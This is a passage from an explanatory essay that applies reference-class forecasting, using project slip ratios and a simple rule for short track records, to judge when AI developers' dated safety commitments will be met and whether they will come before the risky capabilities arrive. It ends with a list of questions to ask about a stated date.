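For example, a developer that promised a measure on 19 February 2026 for 1 January 2027, the dates of Anthropic's two open goals, gave itself 316 days. With a slip ratio of 1.5, the work would take 474 days and finish on 8 June 2027. The table shows how the finish date changes with the ratio.

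| Slip ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Median of computer projects worldwide | 1 January 2027 |
| 1.5 | Median of British computer projects | Early June 2027 |
| 1.6 | Worldwide projects, exceeded by one in five | July 2027 |
| 1.8 | Average of British projects | September 2027 |
| 2.4 | British projects, exceeded by one in five | March 2028 |
| 3.1 | Minimum for a bank that planned in 2013 to meet the Basel risk-data rules by January 2016 | October 2028 |

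The range is more useful than any single row. If the British projects are the right comparison, the measure has an even chance of being ready by early June 2027 and a one in five chance of not being ready by March 2028. An outsider who has to choose one date should consider the consequences of being wrong. A journalist planning a story might use June 2027, while a regulator relying on the measure to prevent serious harm should probably use March 2028.

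The correction also has to change as time passes. Suppose a class has ten cases, nine with slip ratios of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, and one that never finished. The median is 1.1. By 5 December 2026, 289 of the 316 planned days had passed, a ratio of 0.91. If the measure is still unfinished then, the three fastest cases are ruled out, and the median of the other seven is 1.5. So a developer's silence shortly before a deadline is a reason to move the forecast later.

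### What a short record is worth

A developer's own track record is the narrowest reference class available, but few developers have made many dated safety promises that have already come due. A developer that has met its only promise has a hit rate of 100 percent, but that doesn't make it certain to meet the next one.

A simple rule for short records is to estimate the chance of a hit as (hits + 1) / (cases + 2), which adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss. The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any results, that every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. It gives 50 percent with no record and 67 percent after one hit in one case. As the record grows, the imaginary cases matter less. For the Seoul deadline, which nine of 16 companies met, the rule gives 56 percent, the same as the plain hit rate after rounding.

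On a strict count, Anthropic met four of the six goals whose original dates have passed, which gives 5/8, or 63 percent. The company's own grades give 6/8, or 75 percent. xAI missed two dates for its framework and met the third, which gives 2/5, or 40 percent.

Starting from an even chance is itself a guess, and the outsider can start instead from the record of similar commitments. If emissions targets seem the best guide, the outsider can add three imaginary hits and two imaginary misses, which gives a 60 percent starting point, close to the 61 percent of companies that reached their targets. Combining this with Anthropic's strict record of four hits in six gives 7/11, or 64 percent. If the deforestation pledges seem closer, adding five imaginary misses instead gives 4/11, or 36 percent. With only six real cases, the choice of comparison has a large effect on the answer.

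The rule also doesn't account for how hard each promise is. Several of Anthropic's successes were documents or first steps, and its open security goals involve more departments. The 63 percent is therefore probably too high for those goals, although Anthropic did meet its difficult jailbreak goal early.

### When the danger has its own date

A bank that finished its risk-data project a year late spent that year compiling reports by hand, which was costly but manageable. Lateness matters more when a safety measure is meant to be ready before a particular AI capability. If the capability arrives first, people may face the danger unprotected, and a measure that is five months late could miss the whole period when it was most needed.

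Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that means 1 March 2027, a measure due on 1 January has 59 days to spare and will be ready in time only if its slip ratio is below 375/316, or about 1.19. An outsider can then check how often past projects slipped by more than that. More than half of the British computer projects did. Worldwide, the share was between a fifth and a half. This calculation is often more useful than a corrected date, because it doesn't require choosing a single slip ratio.

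Early 2027 is the early end of Anthropic's range, not its best guess, and the capability could arrive much later. It still makes sense to plan for the early end, because being ready too late does far more harm than being ready too soon. A developer can also leave itself more room for delay. For example, a target of 1 September 2026 for the same measure would have allowed a slip ratio of up to 1.9. OMB did something similar with its year 2000 target.

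Outsiders shouldn't count on capabilities falling as far behind forecast as safety measures do, since OpenAI met its goal for an automated research intern on time. If both were equally late, the safety measure might still arrive before the capability.

A developer can remove much of this risk by promising not to deploy a model, or not to develop it further, until the safeguard is ready. If the safeguard is late, the model is then delayed too, instead of people being left unprotected. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, so outsiders now have more reason to care whether it meets the dates in its roadmap.

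### How far the comparison holds

Leading developers now use AI for much of their coding and checking, which none of the organizations in the earlier cases did. This could make the developers' safety work much faster than a government computer project of the 1990s. For example, an automated system helped Anthropic meet its jailbreak goal early.

AI speeds up only the parts of a project it can do. If writing and testing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes that part five times as fast, the whole project still takes 68 percent as long as before. The remaining work may consist of getting approvals, buying equipment or persuading other departments to change how they work. Anthropic's secure research environment slipped partly because the company moved its staff to other security work, and a company still has to choose which projects to staff when coding is faster.

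Faster work doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate either, because a developer that knows its engineers use AI will probably promise an earlier date. If it expects AI to make coding five times as fast but coding becomes only twice as fast, the project will take 80 percent of the time it would have taken without AI, instead of the expected 68 percent, for a slip ratio of about 1.18. A date corrected with past slip ratios will be too late if developers underestimate how much AI helps them, and too early if they overestimate it.

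The comparison also fails for safety goals that nobody knows how to reach. Roads and computer systems are difficult to build, but engineers have built them before. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* acknowledges that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes. Some research goals, such as that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, have no finish date to correct because the research may not succeed.

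For a goal that depends on hard research, it is better to estimate the chance that it will succeed at all, as Kahneman's expert effectively did, than to multiply the planned time by 1.5. It also helps to ask the developer what result it expects by the halfway point. Hard research isn't always late, as the jailbreak goal showed, but that goal had a clear test and a method that the company could improve step by step.

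Publicity could make AI promises more reliable than emissions targets, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and organizations such as METR and the Midas Project compare the developers' promises with their actions. But most companies that missed the Seoul deadline still hadn't published a framework ten months later, so publicity alone may not be enough. California's law adds fines, but only for some promises by large developers.

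Given these uncertainties, an outsider should try several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. The UK government's *TAG A1.2 cost estimation* says that a detailed analysis of a project's own risks does not replace an adjustment based on other projects, or vice versa. For an AI safety measure, this means asking about the plan as well as the record.

### Questions to ask about a stated date

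- What will exist on that date that doesn't exist now, and how could someone outside the company check?
- When did the developer first set the date, and has it changed the date or the wording since?
- Does anyone know how to do the work, or does it depend on a research result?
- How many people and how much computing power does the project have, and which other projects compete for them?
- Does the forecast assume that AI will speed up the work, and by how much?
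- How did the developer's earlier promises of similar size turn out, including any that it stopped mentioning?
- Who will decide whether the work is finished, and who chose and paid them?
- What will happen if the date passes? Will the developer delay a model, pay a fine or only publish an explanation?
- Which capability is the measure meant to guard against, how soon does the developer think it could arrive, and how late could the measure be and still come first?
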